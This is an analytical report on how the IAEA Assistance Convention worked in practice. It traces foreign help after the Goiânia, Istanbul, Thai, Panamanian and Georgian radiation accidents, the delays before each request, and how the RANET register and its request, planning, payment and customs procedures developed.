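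Doctors were giving patients Prussian Blue, a pigment that binds caesium in the gut so that it leaves the body in the faeces instead of returning to the blood. This was its first extensive use after a radiation accident, and it worked well at doses of about three grams a day or more. By about 3 October, the medical team expected Brazil's stocks to run out quickly, so it asked a radiation research society in Neuherberg, West Germany, for more. This is the clearest case of Brazil turning abroad to fill a specific shortage.

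The treaty also offers treatment abroad for the injured, which Brazil apparently did not use. Of the 20 hospital patients, 14 went to Rio de Janeiro and six stayed in Goiânia.

### A request from a state outside the treaty

Brazil had signed the Convention in 1986, but its ratification took effect only on 4 January 1991. A state could promise to apply the Convention provisionally in the meantime, as West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did. The IAEA's circular records no such promise from Brazil.

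As an IAEA member state, Brazil could still call on the agency under Article 2(6). In 1987, a Brazilian request "under" the Convention could therefore mean asking for the agency's own resources and its help as an intermediary, both of which were useful.

Article 2 did not require any of the nine governments to answer Brazil promptly, and Brazil did not have to give their teams the protection in Articles 8 and 10. Hungary and the Soviet Union were already parties to the treaty, but they had obligations under it only to other parties, and Brazil was not one. Three other helpers were applying the treaty provisionally, but this did not create duties between them and Brazil, because Brazil had not agreed to apply it in return.

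A foreign doctor who made a mistake at the naval hospital would therefore have depended on Brazilian law or some other agreement for protection. Experts sent by the IAEA may have been better protected than those sent by governments, because the agency has a separate agreement on its privileges and immunities. The governments could also have adopted the 1984 model terms at the time, but the IAEA does not mention this in its description of the aid.

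Brazil ratified the convention without declarations, so from 1991 it would have owed a visiting team from another party the full protection of both articles. Even if Brazil had been bound by the convention in 1987, it would have owed little to the American or French teams, because neither the United States nor France had ratified it by then.

Of the seven countries whose help the IAEA arranged, only Hungary was a party to the convention. The agency's Director General therefore gave the convention too much credit in calling the accident the first test of the agency's role in helping to coordinate the actions of "States Party".

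### Did the treaty bring help sooner?

Without the date of the message or of the first arrivals, nobody can measure how long Brazil waited. But the Brazilian timetable limits the difference foreign help could have made. If the message reached Vienna on the morning of 30 September and helpers left within a day, they would have landed on about 2 October, when the initial phase was nearly over. They could still have helped in the following weeks, when patients had bone marrow failure and deepening burns, and during the decontamination, which continued until March 1988.

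All nine governments helped although no treaty obliged them to, including Argentina, which had not signed the convention. The Chernobyl accident had happened only 17 months earlier, and a radiation accident that killed members of the public would have attracted attention anywhere. The IAEA also had a working relationship with Brazil already, so it might well have found experts and equipment even without the convention.

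The equipment from Hungary, Israel and the Netherlands is the best evidence in the treaty's favour. These countries appear only on the IAEA's side of the list, so the agency may have found suppliers that Brazil would not have thought to approach. A government has little time to contact many countries in an emergency, and a single request to Vienna could save much of that work. This benefit is modest and comes from the agency's role as a go-between. The rules on liability and immunity protected no one, so they can't explain why anyone came.

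The review was meant to assess how effective international cooperation had been, but its report covers the subject only in a short appendix, which leaves evaluating the aid for later.

### Instruments in heat and rain

Much of the equipment the IAEA arranged was for monitoring radiation, and the conditions in Goiânia were hard on it. The French edition of the IAEA's report describes CNEN's experience with each type of instrument. Staff wrapped detectors in plastic bags to keep out rain and contamination, but the bags made the detectors awkward to handle and hard to read. Heat impaired the digital displays, which were also difficult to see in bright sun. Rain got into the telescopic poles of some detectors, and the crews had to dry them with a hairdryer.

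Several instruments needed gas. The crews used cigarette-lighter gas, but the gas available in Brazil was of poor quality and fouled the counters. CNEN recorded five breakdowns or repairs among seven contamination monitors that needed gas, compared with three among 27 dose-rate meters that used Geiger-Müller tubes, which were simpler instruments. The two tables list 14 breakdowns or repairs among 78 instruments in total, but do not separate foreign equipment from Brazilian.

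Most of the equipment therefore kept working, and the instructions may have caused as much trouble as the weather. The first teams were experienced in monitoring but later had to use instruments whose characteristics they did not know. As the work grew, CNEN took on many people with little practical experience and had to teach them the basics. Crews also measured in different ways. Equipment from half a dozen countries was welcome but probably added to these difficulties.

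Fast scintillation meters designed for mineral surveys were among the most useful instruments. Once the teams obtained them, they could find small hot spots quickly, and one meter detected a contaminated bale of paper on a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour.

### What CNEN wanted next time

CNEN drew 13 lessons from the accident. The first is that a long delay before discovery can worsen contamination from a broken source, and several others concern foreign help.

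CNEN concluded that how well international assistance works depends on the infrastructure of the country receiving it. Brazil had a national institute that could calibrate instruments, laboratories that could estimate doses from blood samples, and doctors who knew which drug to order. A country without these would have got less out of the same equipment. CNEN also complained that emergency courses generally assumed strong organisations and conditions known in advance, whereas many countries had different equipment, harsher climates and other ways of running things. It wanted courses to be held in developing countries too.

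CNEN suggested that international organisations keep a record of available equipment and a set of instruments ready to ship. It also wanted records of experts by field. The treaty already required parties to tell the IAEA what they could offer, but few states had joined by then, and CNEN evidently thought something more usable was needed. CNEN argued that experts should take part in all the work that needed doing, and remarked that the supposedly "better" reports on the accident had come from specialists who had not done so.

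CNEN also asked for changes to customs rules that would make it easier to import equipment and send it out again, but this lesson does not describe any particular shipment that was held up. Article 8 addresses this problem, but Brazil had not yet accepted it, so part of the remedy was up to Brazil. The IAEA answered the requests for lists and easier customs treatment only years later, with its register of national teams and guidance on moving equipment across borders.

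CNEN also proposed regional emergency centres on every continent. The review panel was less ambitious and recommended regional training, with field exercises in typical local conditions, and regular exchanges about each country's strengths and weaknesses. It wanted the IAEA to "continue in its aim to provide unbureaucratic assistance", which suggests that the panel had no serious complaint about the paperwork in 1987. However, the IAEA had helped to organise the review, so it was partly judging itself.

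Brazil's decision to invite that review may have been as useful to other countries as anything Brazil learned about shipping equipment. CNEN's deputy coordinator had read a report on a similar accident in Mexico in 1983, which led him to persuade his colleagues to survey the contamination thoroughly before cleaning up. Other countries could now read about Goiânia in the same way. According to the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA) in *Goiania's Legacy*, Brazil's request that the IAEA draw lessons from the accident led to more open reporting of later ones.

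## Lost sources and injured patients: requests from 1988 to 2010

Later governments also let the IAEA publish accounts of their accidents, and several of these give the exact date of the request for help, which is not known for Brazil's. Requests from Turkey (now Türkiye), Thailand, Panama and Georgia between 1999 and 2002 show delays before anyone realised that radiation was the cause, before governments asked for help, and before the help arrived.

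Georgia requested the widest range of help. It asked for the recovery of two sources from snowbound mountains and treatment abroad for two of the injured.

### Two hot objects in the snow

On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia in western Georgia drove into the forest to collect firewood. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014), they found two metal cylinders on a path at about 18:00. Each weighed 8 to 10 kilograms, and the snow had melted for about a metre around them. It was getting dark, so the men decided to spend the night there and use the cylinders as heaters. They lit a fire and sat facing it, with the cylinders behind their backs. Two of the men lay for an hour or more with the metal about ten centimetres from their skin. About three hours after first touching the cylinders, all three began to feel sick, and they vomited through the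 night.

The cylinders came from Soviet radioisotope thermoelectric generators, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity in places without a power line. Eight of these generators had arrived in Georgia in the early 1980s to run a radio link between two hydroelectric stations. Work on one station stopped, nobody looked after the generators, and by the end of the 1990s someone had taken them apart. The authorities recovered one pair of sources in 1998 and another in 1999, without serious injuries. The men from Lia had found the third pair. The last two sources were still missing in 2014.

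Each cylinder held strontium-90 with an original activity of at least 1,295 terabecquerels, about 25 times that of the Goiânia source. A steel capsule stops the beta particles that strontium-90 emits, but as they slow down they produce X-rays, which pass through the steel. The sources' certificates gave a dose rate of one sievert an hour at one metre. Nineteen years of decay had reduced this to about 0.6 sieverts an hour, but the rate at ten centimetres would have been tens of times higher.

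One of the men saw a village doctor on 4 December but did not mention the cylinders. The doctor suspected poisoning and gave him a saline drip. Over the next two weeks, two of the men developed burning pain on their backs and the third on his right hand. Their families then went to the police, who sent the men to hospital. On 22 December, 20 days after the exposure, doctors in the town of Zugdidi diagnosed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body.

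The next day, the first search for the sources failed because of bad weather and a nearly impassable road. A second team reached them on 29 December, measured the radiation and made a video. On 4 January 2002, Georgia asked the IAEA for advice on doses, source recovery and medical care.

### Two missions and a change of opinion

The first IAEA mission began the next day and lasted until 11 January. Its task was to find out what had happened and what else Georgia needed. IAEA experts joined a Georgian attempt to reach the sources on 6 and 7 January but had to turn back because of the weather. The team also briefed 18 Georgian doctors who were screening 300 local people, none of whom had radiation injuries.

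The team was too optimistic about the three patients. It thought their treatment in Tbilisi was appropriate and could continue there, and it described the burns on the two men's backs as healing by themselves. During the second mission, from 27 January to 9 February, the local doctors considered it essential to move both men to a specialised hospital, and the visiting team strongly agreed. On 31 January, Georgia made a second request, for treatment abroad.

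The first team may have described the burns accurately, since such injuries can deepen for months. But a week's visit soon after diagnosis is a poor basis for deciding where a patient should spend the next year. Someone with the same experience needs to examine the patient again a few weeks later. That happened here because the IAEA returned for the recovery of the sources.

The IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2006) later described a similar sequence. After any initial assessment, the agency draws up a detailed action plan. Before the main team can go, the requesting State has to accept the plan, and the agency then has to obtain authorisation from other governments and organisations to send what the plan requires.

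### Twenty minutes beside the sources

Georgian institutions planned and carried out the recovery. They trained 41 people, assigned 24 to the operation and held rehearsals in similar conditions. They also built a 5.5-tonne lead container, made long-handled tools and adapted an old army lorry to carry the load.

The plan limited each worker to 10 millisieverts, half the Georgian limit for emergency work. The tools kept workers roughly two metres from the two sources, which together gave a dose rate of 300 millisieverts an hour at two metres. A leader therefore called for a replacement every forty seconds, in which time a worker at that distance would have received about 3.3 millisieverts.

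On 2 February, the convoy took three and a half hours to cover the last 18 kilometres, with a tractor towing vehicles through fresh snow. The crew then moved both sources into the container in twenty minutes. The highest dose on the IAEA's 22 dosimeters was 1.16 millisieverts, and all the readings together came to about 7 millisieverts, less than the plan allowed for one person. The main difficulty was the container's lid, which workers had to tilt by hand at close range because the ground was uneven. This increased their doses.

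The IAEA supplied the dosimeters, helped with training and checked the work against international safety standards. Its team leader spoke to the press at the request of two ministries. Georgia paid for the operation from its state budget. Foreign experts probably made the operation safer, but Georgia already had people who had recovered such sources.

The recovery was also less urgent than it looked. The sources were intact and far from any houses, and the IAEA concluded that they could have stayed where they were until spring or summer if the authorities had marked the area and warned local people. The government went ahead in winter because people in the district were growing more frightened. Prompt foreign help could do more for the patients than for the recovery.

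### Treatment in Moscow and Paris

The man with the injured hand left hospital on 23 January. The other two entered hospitals abroad on 21 February, three weeks after Georgia's second request. One went to the Burnasyan centre in Moscow and the other to the Percy military hospital in Paris. Article 2(5) of the convention provides for medical treatment abroad.

In Paris, surgeons covered the wound with artificial skin and then grafted the patient's own skin five times. With the last graft, they also used a flap of omentum, the fatty tissue that covers the intestines. He went home on 18 March 2003, after 390 days. The patient in Moscow, whom doctors also treated for tuberculosis, died on 13 May 2004 with damage to several organs.

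An assisting State takes on much more when it accepts a patient for treatment than when it sends a team. Experts are usually home within a week or two, but a patient may occupy a specialist bed for more than a year. In its foreword, the IAEA thanks France and Russia for their support but does not mention who paid.

An earlier accident in Georgia led to an even longer commitment. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lilo* describes how sources abandoned by a site's previous owner exposed 11 people over a long period. One of them had a skin graft at the Percy hospital in 1997 and improved, but his condition worsened years later. The IAEA reports that Georgia asked for more help in May 2016 and that he returned to Percy in March 2019. He may have received other help in the meantime, but nearly three years is a long wait for a patient whose condition Georgia's environment minister called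 critical.

The minister placed the 2016 request under the Convention, so it counts as an invocation. The legal basis for the help in 1997 is unclear, because the agency's summary of the accident does not mention a request under the treaty. Georgia appears to have joined the Convention only in 2010. If so, it was not yet a party in 2002, much like Brazil in 1987. The Lia request still counts as an invocation, because the IAEA treated it as made under the Convention.

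### The dates in four countries

The accident in Turkey began with two shielded containers that a company had stored in an Istanbul building without permission. The building's new owners sold them as scrap, and a family of scrap collectors broke them open at home. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Istanbul* (2000) reports that ten people developed acute radiation syndrome from a cobalt-60 source of 3.3 terabecquerels.

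In Thailand, scrap collectors obtained part of a disused radiotherapy machine, and a junkyard worker near Bangkok cut it open with a torch. The cobalt-60 source inside had an activity of 15.7 terabecquerels. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002), ten people received high doses and three of them died.

Staff at Panama's National Oncology Institute entered data for treatment plans in a way that produced wrong results, and 28 cancer patients received up to twice the intended dose. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports the findings of the team that Panama requested.

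The figures in brackets show the time since the previous stage. For Panama and Lia, the last column gives the day the mission began.

| Accident | Main exposure | Recognition | Request | First team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 13 December 1998 | 8 January 1999 (26 days) | 12 January (4 days) | 13 January (1 day) |
| Samut Prakarn | 1 February 2000 | 18 February (17 days) | 24 February (6 days) | 26 February (2 days) |
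| Panama | From August 2000 | March 2001 (about 7 months) | 22 May (7 to 12 weeks) | 26 May (4 days) |
| Lia | 2 December 2001 | 22 December (20 days) | 4 January 2002 (13 days) | 5 January (1 day) |

In every case, the longest delay was before recognition and the shortest was between the request and the team's arrival. In the three accidents with exact dates, the delays added up to 90 days: 63 before recognition, 23 between recognition and the request, and four between the request and the day a team arrived or set out.

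Four accidents are a small sample. The IAEA also writes such reports mostly about serious accidents, which may be the ones people were slowest to recognise. But the differences are large, and Goiânia fits the pattern, with 15 days between the first vomiting and the first suspicion of radiation.

An arrival within a day or two is quick. It suggests that once a government had asked, the IAEA could find suitable people and send them without long negotiations, but it does not prove that the treaty was necessary.

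### Weeks of wrong diagnoses

In Istanbul, six people began vomiting on the afternoon they took the containers apart. A private clinic diagnosed food poisoning the next day. Over the following four weeks the victims saw several doctors, none of whom ordered a blood count. When a hospital did one, the five worst affected had about a tenth of the normal number of white blood cells, so this routine test could have alerted doctors much earlier.

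The Thai patients went to hospital in the middle of February with burned hands, vomiting and hair loss. Doctors at Samut Prakarn Hospital compared three similar cases and concluded that radiation might be the cause. At 11:10 on 18 February, 17 days into the accident, one of the doctors telephoned the national atomic energy office. Two officers reached the hospital by 12:30 and used detectors to trace the radiation to the junkyard that evening, about eight hours after the call.

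The machine had carried the international radiation symbol and a warning label, but the scrap collectors did not understand the symbol and could not read the label's language. The containers in Istanbul had also carried the symbol.

Late recognition also makes help less useful. Laboratories in Turkey, Britain, France and the Netherlands estimated the Istanbul patients' doses from dicentrics, the damaged chromosomes described earlier. Their pooled curve was Y = 0.001 + 0.030D + 0.060D², where Y is the number of dicentrics per cell and D is the dose in gray. A dose of three gray received all at once should therefore leave about 63 dicentrics per 100 cells. The laboratories then adjusted the D² term because the exposure had lasted several hours.

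The laboratories could not fully correct for the month that passed before sampling. Cells with dicentrics cannot divide properly and die off, so a late sample contains too few of them. Three of the laboratories also counted translocations, in which chromosomes have exchanged pieces in a way that cells can survive. This method gave doses about 20 per cent higher on average than the dicentric counts. The first Turkish results were ready some two days after sampling, and early British results agreed with them. Turkey already had a competent laboratory, and earlier samples would have helped it more than foreign assistance.

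### Why governments waited to ask

Turkey and Thailand recovered their sources before they requested help. On 9 January the Turkish crew lifted out a part it mistook for the source, and it recovered the source itself the following evening. The Thai crew searched the scrap with an electromagnet on a five-metre bamboo pole. It also used a screen that glows under radiation, but could not see the glow until the moonlight faded. It had the source in a lead container at 00:20 on 20 February.

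Both countries were therefore responding to their accidents while they delayed asking for help. A foreign recovery team would probably have arrived too late to be useful in Turkey, and perhaps in Thailand. Both governments first asked for medical advice, which they could still use.

In the Istanbul case, the IAEA offered help before Turkey requested it. On 11 January, staff at its Emergency Response Centre, the forerunner of the IEC, saw Turkish news reports of radiation poisoning. They contacted the Turkish atomic energy authority and faxed an offer of specialists in radiation injuries. Turkey's formal request arrived the next day. Thailand told the agency about its accident on 21 February and asked for a team three days later.

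Two cases are too few to show that the offer was decisive. But a specific offer spares officials from having to decide what to ask for and find out whether anyone can provide it. It also lets a government accept help without being the first to suggest it needs it.

Panama waited much longer. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC (2001), reported that the cancer institute confirmed the overdoses in March 2001. The institute's doctors announced them at a press conference on 18 May, and the government asked for help four days later. Publicity may have prompted the request, although no official seems to have given that as the reason. The patients had already received their overdoses, but a faster request could have brought specialists to examine them weeks earlier.

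### What the visitors did

Three doctors, from France, the United Kingdom and the IAEA, left for Istanbul on the afternoon of Turkey's request and landed after midnight. They examined 15 patients that day and approved of the Turkish doctors' care. They also recommended large transfusions of platelets, which help blood clot, for four patients who might otherwise bleed to death. They said that two young patients could go home.

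One patient received 24 units of platelets that night, and the patient's platelet count quickly returned to a safe level. The IAEA could not establish whether such large transfusions worked better than ordinary ones. All ten patients with acute radiation syndrome survived, though one later lost the tip of a finger.

On 14 January, Turkey reported that a second source might be missing and asked for advice on finding it. Two IAEA specialists flew in with detectors the next day. They searched the neighbourhood and then a smelting works 90 kilometres away that had taken some of the scrap, and found nothing above background radiation. They made 14 recommendations, including installing a radiation monitor at the works. The second container had probably been empty, but the records of the Turkish company and its American supplier contradicted each other, so nobody could be sure.

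The team in Thailand, two IAEA staff and three Japanese doctors who specialised in radiation injuries, spent a week advising on the patients' care. The three patients who died were all junkyard workers, and better advice might not have saved them. At least two had probably received more than six gray.

Panama received six experts from France, Japan, the United States and the IAEA, according to UN News' *UN atomic energy agency to assist Panama in wake of radiological accident*. They were to make sure the radiotherapy machine was safe, estimate the doses and examine the patients. Five patients had died by the time of the American notice, and the NRC understood that radiation had caused some of the deaths.

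The experts could not undo the overdoses, but they could explain them to hospitals in other countries. The IAEA sent their preliminary conclusions to governments' contact points on 2 June, the day after the mission ended. This warning would have helped patients abroad more if Panama had asked for help in March.

### Legal protection and the bill

The rules on immunity and liability do not appear to have determined whether experts came to these countries. Thailand had opted out of both sets of rules, Turkey had rejected the duty to take over claims against its helpers, and Georgia was apparently not a party to the convention. Foreign doctors still reached Istanbul within hours of the request and Bangkok within two days.

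The agency's separate agreement on privileges and immunities, which the IAEA says Turkey accepted in 1978, may have protected the experts. It may have covered the French and British doctors, since they travelled as part of an IAEA team.

These teams also faced fairly low legal risk, because most of them gave advice while local doctors treated the patients and local crews handled the sources. A foreign surgeon or crane driver would have had more reason to worry about a lawsuit. The easy arrivals in Istanbul and Bangkok are therefore weak evidence about missions in which foreign teams do the dangerous work themselves.

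Payment is harder to trace. The IAEA's descriptions of its missions to Istanbul and Bangkok do not mention a bill, and in Georgia a payer is named only for the source recovery. Most governments could easily afford a few air fares and a week of several doctors' time. The two long hospital stays after the Lia accident must have cost far more, so they would have been a better test of the treaty's vague reimbursement rules.

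### Tokaimura, where Japan did not ask

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction. Radiation alarms sounded at once, and within an hour the company had told the government what it suspected. The accident was recognized almost immediately because it happened at a nuclear site with detectors and trained staff.

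The chain reaction continued on and off for about twenty hours, until workers drained the cooling water around the tank, which had been reflecting neutrons back into it. Two of the three men later died. Japan was a party to the Convention but made no request under it. The IAEA sent a small fact-finding team in mid-October, after the emergency was over.

The most likely reason is that Japan had the specialists it needed. It had nuclear physicists who could work out how to stop the reaction, and hospitals with experience of radiation injuries and bone marrow failure. Five months later, three Japanese doctors advised colleagues in Thailand.

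## Building a register of national teams, 2000 to 2018

In 1999, the IAEA found doctors for Istanbul within a day, although it had no register of national teams. It set one up in 2000, 13 years after the Convention came into force. The Convention already required parties to report what they could lend, and CNEN had asked for a usable record after the Goiânia accident.

### A network that few states joined

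The first version was the Emergency Response Network (ERNET). The IAEA intended it as a worldwide network of qualified teams that could respond quickly and, in principle, within their own regions. A manual issued in 2000 and updated in 2002 set out the criteria members had to meet.

Too few states were taking part in the network, so in June 2003 competent authorities from the parties to the two 1986 treaties met in Vienna and recommended a technical meeting on how to attract more. Participants at that meeting, in March 2004, developed a new concept for the network and wrote a completely new manual. The competent authorities accepted the draft in July 2005 as resolving "the critical issues that had been hindering participation". The agency published the manual in 2006 and renamed the network the Response Assistance Network (RANET).

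In its summary of these meetings, the IAEA does not name the critical issues or give the number of ERNET members, but the later manuals offer some clues. ERNET was a network of teams to be sent to emergencies, whereas RANET is a network of states that each register particular kinds of help, which the manual calls National Assistance Capabilities. A state may offer only a laboratory that works from its own country. It can refuse any request and can set its terms when a request arrives. A government that could not keep a team ready to fly, or did not want to promise one, therefore had less reason to stay out of RANET. This is only a plausible explanation, since ERNET may already have had some of these features.

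The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Response Network Launches* reports that the network became operational when four countries made its first pledges. A news agency story reproduced in JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2008) dates the announcement to February 2008, about two years after the new manual. Finland offered a laboratory that estimates radiation doses, and the United States offered data analysis and models of how a radioactive plume spreads. Specialists could do all of this work from their own countries. Mexico and Sri Lanka offered to search for and recover radioactive sources, which requires sending people.

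The word "first" suggests that any members of ERNET had to register again. Some later accounts, such as Gulf Today (2024), date RANET to 2000, presumably because they count its years as ERNET.

In the 2010 edition of the manual, the agency rearranged the categories of help to make registration easier. It also gave the network its present name, the Response and Assistance Network. No country registered in 2011, according to the IAEA, although several expressed interest after the Fukushima accident that year.

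Better lists of teams did not obviously make help arrive sooner. ERNET existed when Panama and Georgia asked for help in 2001 and 2002, but the first missions to those countries began no sooner after the request than the one to Istanbul had. If a register helps, it is probably when an emergency requires several teams at once or a skill that few countries have.

### Eight kinds of help

The registration form in the IAEA's 2018 manual lists 46 capabilities in eight functional areas. The 2013 edition listed 41, according to IAEA slides from October of that year.

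| Functional area | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installation assessment and advice | 8 | Reactor design and operation, spent fuel, robots and drones |
| Source search and recovery | 5 | Searches on foot, by vehicle, from the air or at sea |
| Radiation survey | 5 | Measuring dose rates over an area, controlling access to a scene |
| Sampling and analysis | 6 | Testing soil and water, preserving evidence |
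| Radiological assessment and advice | 8 | Forecasting a plume, protecting public health |
| Decontamination | 2 | Expert advice, practical support |
| Medical support | 4 | Triage, emergency treatment, psychological support |
| Dose assessment | 8 | Counting damaged chromosomes, measuring radioactivity in the body |

A state can register a capability as a Field Assistance Team, as External Based Support, or as both. Field teams travel to the accident with their equipment, while external support works from its own offices or laboratories. Dose assessment suits external support especially well, because items can be sent to a laboratory instead of a specialist travelling to the accident. Some laboratories can estimate a dose from the electronic chips, buttons or jewellery that a victim had on at the time.

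The form has a separate category for field teams that can work after a suspected malicious act, when the accident site may also be a crime scene. The category covers five capabilities, including surveys on foot and threat assessment.

A requesting State can ask for things that are not on the list. The manual's model request, for instance, includes help with public concern and the media. States may also register goods they could give, lend or sell, such as pumps, generators, lead shielding and boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and so helps stop a chain reaction. The agency added this option in response to lessons Japan had identified.

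### How a state registers

The competent authority completes a form describing its experts, its equipment and the organisations they belong to. The government then sends the application through its foreign ministry or its permanent mission to the IAEA. Under the IAEA's manual, agency staff compare the application with the technical specifications for each capability. They ask for missing details, or give written reasons if they cannot accept the application.

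In 2013 only parties to the Convention could register. By 2018 the IAEA was encouraging other states to register too. Registration is a way for a party to meet its treaty obligation to report what it could lend, according to the IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)*.

The state pays to keep its capabilities ready. Everyone who might travel needs a valid passport, current immunisations, medical clearance for fieldwork and a signed statement that they are willing to go. Their organisations must keep written procedures for calling people in, shipping equipment and doing the work. A field team may have to bring protective equipment for its first 72 hours, along with food and water if the disaster has destroyed local supplies.

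At least every two years, the state must check that what it registered is still available and update its entry. It should report major changes sooner. The IAEA says it also asks states to confirm their entries every two years, and that they have been able to make changes online since 2016. A small team's entry can still become outdated between checks. A group of four may lose its only doctor a month after its government confirms the entry, and the register will be wrong until someone corrects it.

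Checks on quality depend largely on the state's cooperation. The IAEA may watch a team in an exercise or a real emergency. It can also send a review team that includes experts from other countries, but only if the state requests the review and endorses the reviewers. If the reviewers find a capability inadequate, the agency removes it from the register until the state has made the necessary improvements at its own expense. A government with doubts about its team therefore has a reason not to invite a review.

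### What registration does not promise

Registering a team does not commit a country to sending it. When a request arrives, the competent authority decides whether its people are available and whether it wants to send them. Some governments require further approval. REAC/TS, the American centre that helped after the Goiânia accident, registered its medical team but needs permission from the National Nuclear Security Administration to send it abroad, according to REAC/TS's *Response Assistance Network (RANET) Asset*. The United Arab Emirates will also put each request through its own approval process, Gulf Today reported.

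A list without commitments is mainly a directory, but it still saves time if its entries are accurate and the people listed answer the telephone. A state may have good reason to refuse a request. If a reactor accident affects several neighbouring countries, each will want its own laboratory at home. A binding promise would also deter governments from registering, and ERNET had already shown how hard it was to attract them.

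The manual does not set a common deadline for teams to leave. A state may describe its timetable for sending a team when it registers, as the IAEA's slides suggested in 2013. Under the 2018 procedure, it estimates in each offer of help how long it needs to get ready. An official planning for an accident therefore cannot assume that a registered team will leave within any fixed time.

Much of the equipment an affected state might want, such as robots and pumps, belongs to companies, which cannot register it themselves. Under the IAEA's rules, the competent authority must first certify that the equipment is suitable, and then make sure its certifications stay current. The requesting state can therefore deal with a government instead of a supplier it doesn't know.

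Certification does not oblige the company to lend its equipment. The government would presumably need a contract saying how quickly the company must release a robot and who pays if the robot comes back too contaminated to use. Without one, the government might register a robot that is working for a customer on the day of an accident.

### From the request to the offers

The 2018 manual includes a worked example that resembles the Goiânia accident. In an imaginary country called State E, a sealed caesium-137 source of 40 terabecquerels has ruptured. The authorities have found 75 people who need immediate medical attention.

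State E's competent authority fills in a request form on the IAEA's restricted website for emergencies, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The agency prefers this route, but a government can also fax or telephone the IEC at any hour. The permanent mission may make the request too, but not through the website form. On the form, the competent authority describes what has happened, what the authorities have done and which capabilities they want, in the field or remotely. It also marks whether the request is an official one under the Convention.

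The first possible delay comes before anyone sends the form, because a duty officer who can describe the accident may still need a minister's approval to ask for foreign help. Under the manual, governments should include their arrangements for requesting help in their national emergency plans. The time to decide whose signature is necessary is when they write those plans.

At the IEC, the Emergency Response Manager checks that the request concerns a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an Assistance Officer to handle it. The Assistance Officer searches the register for the capabilities State E wants. If no country has registered them, the officer may approach governments that have shown the right skills in earlier emergencies or exercises, so the agency can still look for help outside the register, as it did before 2000.

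When the needs are unclear, the officer may recommend sending a small assessment mission first, much as the IAEA did in Georgia after the Lia accident. This adds some delay, because the team may need visas and someone has to pay for its flights. The delay is usually worth accepting if it avoids sending a search team to a country that needs surgeons.

The Assistance Officer next alerts the national warning points, the offices that governments keep on call to receive such messages. These offices pass the alert to their competent authorities. The agency shows the request only to States that have registered a relevant capability or that the requesting State has named. This helps a government that wants to be discreet, but a country with a suitable team that it has not registered may never learn that the team was needed.

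Each willing government replies with an offer that describes its team and equipment and states when they could be ready, how long they could stay and on what terms. The procedure sets no deadline for this reply. Payment can delay it, because a competent authority may have to ask its finance ministry whether the help is free. The manual therefore calls for governments to consider their financial terms in advance.

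The requesting State can read the helper's terms on the offer form before accepting, but the form does not settle who should pay. The Assistance Officer forwards the offers to State E and helps it choose among them.

### Negotiating the Assistance Action Plan

The Assistance Officer then drafts an Assistance Action Plan with all the governments involved. It describes the emergency and sets out the tasks, the leaders and members of each team, the timetable, and the arrangements for safety, confidentiality, money, immunity and ending the mission. The IAEA and every government taking part must sign it.

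State E's plan needs six signatures because four countries are helping. Their signatories come from a regulator, an atomic energy commission, a nuclear safety administration and a foreign ministry. One missing official could delay the whole mission or force the others to redraft the plan without that country. To reduce this risk, the manual makes each registered state responsible for identifying who may sign. Any later change must also be sent to all the parties before it takes effect.

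A government may put its team on standby during the negotiations, but the IEC asks for activation only after the requesting State has accepted the plan. External Based Support also needs a plan, even though nobody has to travel, but information and simple advice do not. A foreign specialist can therefore answer a doctor's questions by telephone on the first evening, while a laboratory abroad formally needs a signed plan before it starts counting chromosomes. A shorter plan for laboratory work would be an easy improvement, since this work involves no visas and much less legal risk.

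Some of the standard terms could lead to disputes. One requires the requesting State to give the mission "unfettered access" to all the people, places and information necessary for its work. A government may hesitate to sign this if the source came from a military base or if the police are holding a suspect.

The model plan gives the requesting State more control over publicity than Article 6 of the treaty does. Team members may not give information to the media before, during or after the mission unless that State's authorities agree. This near-veto may make a nervous government more willing to ask for help.

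### Who pays under the plan

The IAEA may use its regular budget or other funds to pay the initial costs of sending a mission. If it can't do so in time, the assisting States may pay and seek repayment later. In the example, the agency pays to mobilise and deploy the mission, and three of the four helpers offer their services free. State E provides hotels, local transport, interpreters and workrooms at no charge.

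The fourth helper, State D, wants State E to reimburse it "wholly or partly" for any specialised hospital treatment. This would probably be the most expensive help in the plan, yet the plan does not say what share State E must pay or set a maximum. The annex on State D's contribution also lists its special conditions as "None", so in a real mission the two states could rely on different pages. Agreeing a daily rate and an upper limit before a patient travels would avoid such a dispute, although it might take another day of negotiation.

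The model plan offers even less on liability, only referring all claims to Article 10 of the Convention. If State E had rejected the duty to take over claims against its helpers, that reference would not restore the protection. Their lawyers would have to ask for a specific promise, which could delay the helpers' signature. Under the manual, each assisting State should also insure its people and equipment or bear the risk itself, as far as Article 10 allows. The IAEA accepts no liability for either.

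The immunity clause covers the agency, its officials and its experts under the agency's separate agreement on privileges and immunities. It does not specify whether members of a national team count as the agency's experts. They probably have a good argument that they do, because they are taking part in an IAEA mission. But a government whose team will handle a broken caesium source should want that status written into the plan, especially if the requesting State has opted out of Article 8.

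### Visas and customs papers

Once the signatures are in place, the mission leader has to confirm before departure that the team has visas for the requesting State and any transit countries. The Convention obliges the requesting State to make entry easier, but the manual does not create an emergency visa or a waiver. If a team includes several nationalities, one member could be unable to board the aircraft for lack of a visa.

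The IAEA encourages states to obtain an ATA Carnet, an international customs document, for all equipment that a field team might take. The carnet lets goods enter a country temporarily without duties or import taxes, provided that they leave within 12 months. National associations issue the carnets, and an international system of guarantees covers the duties if the goods stay behind. A team can use the same carnet to leave home, cross other countries, enter the requesting State and return.

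Carnets partly provide the easier customs treatment that CNEN wanted after the Goiânia accident. They also work in a country that has rejected Article 8's exemption from duties, as long as that country accepts carnets. When the manual appeared, 86 countries and territories accepted them, so at least 107 of the 193 members of the United Nations did not.

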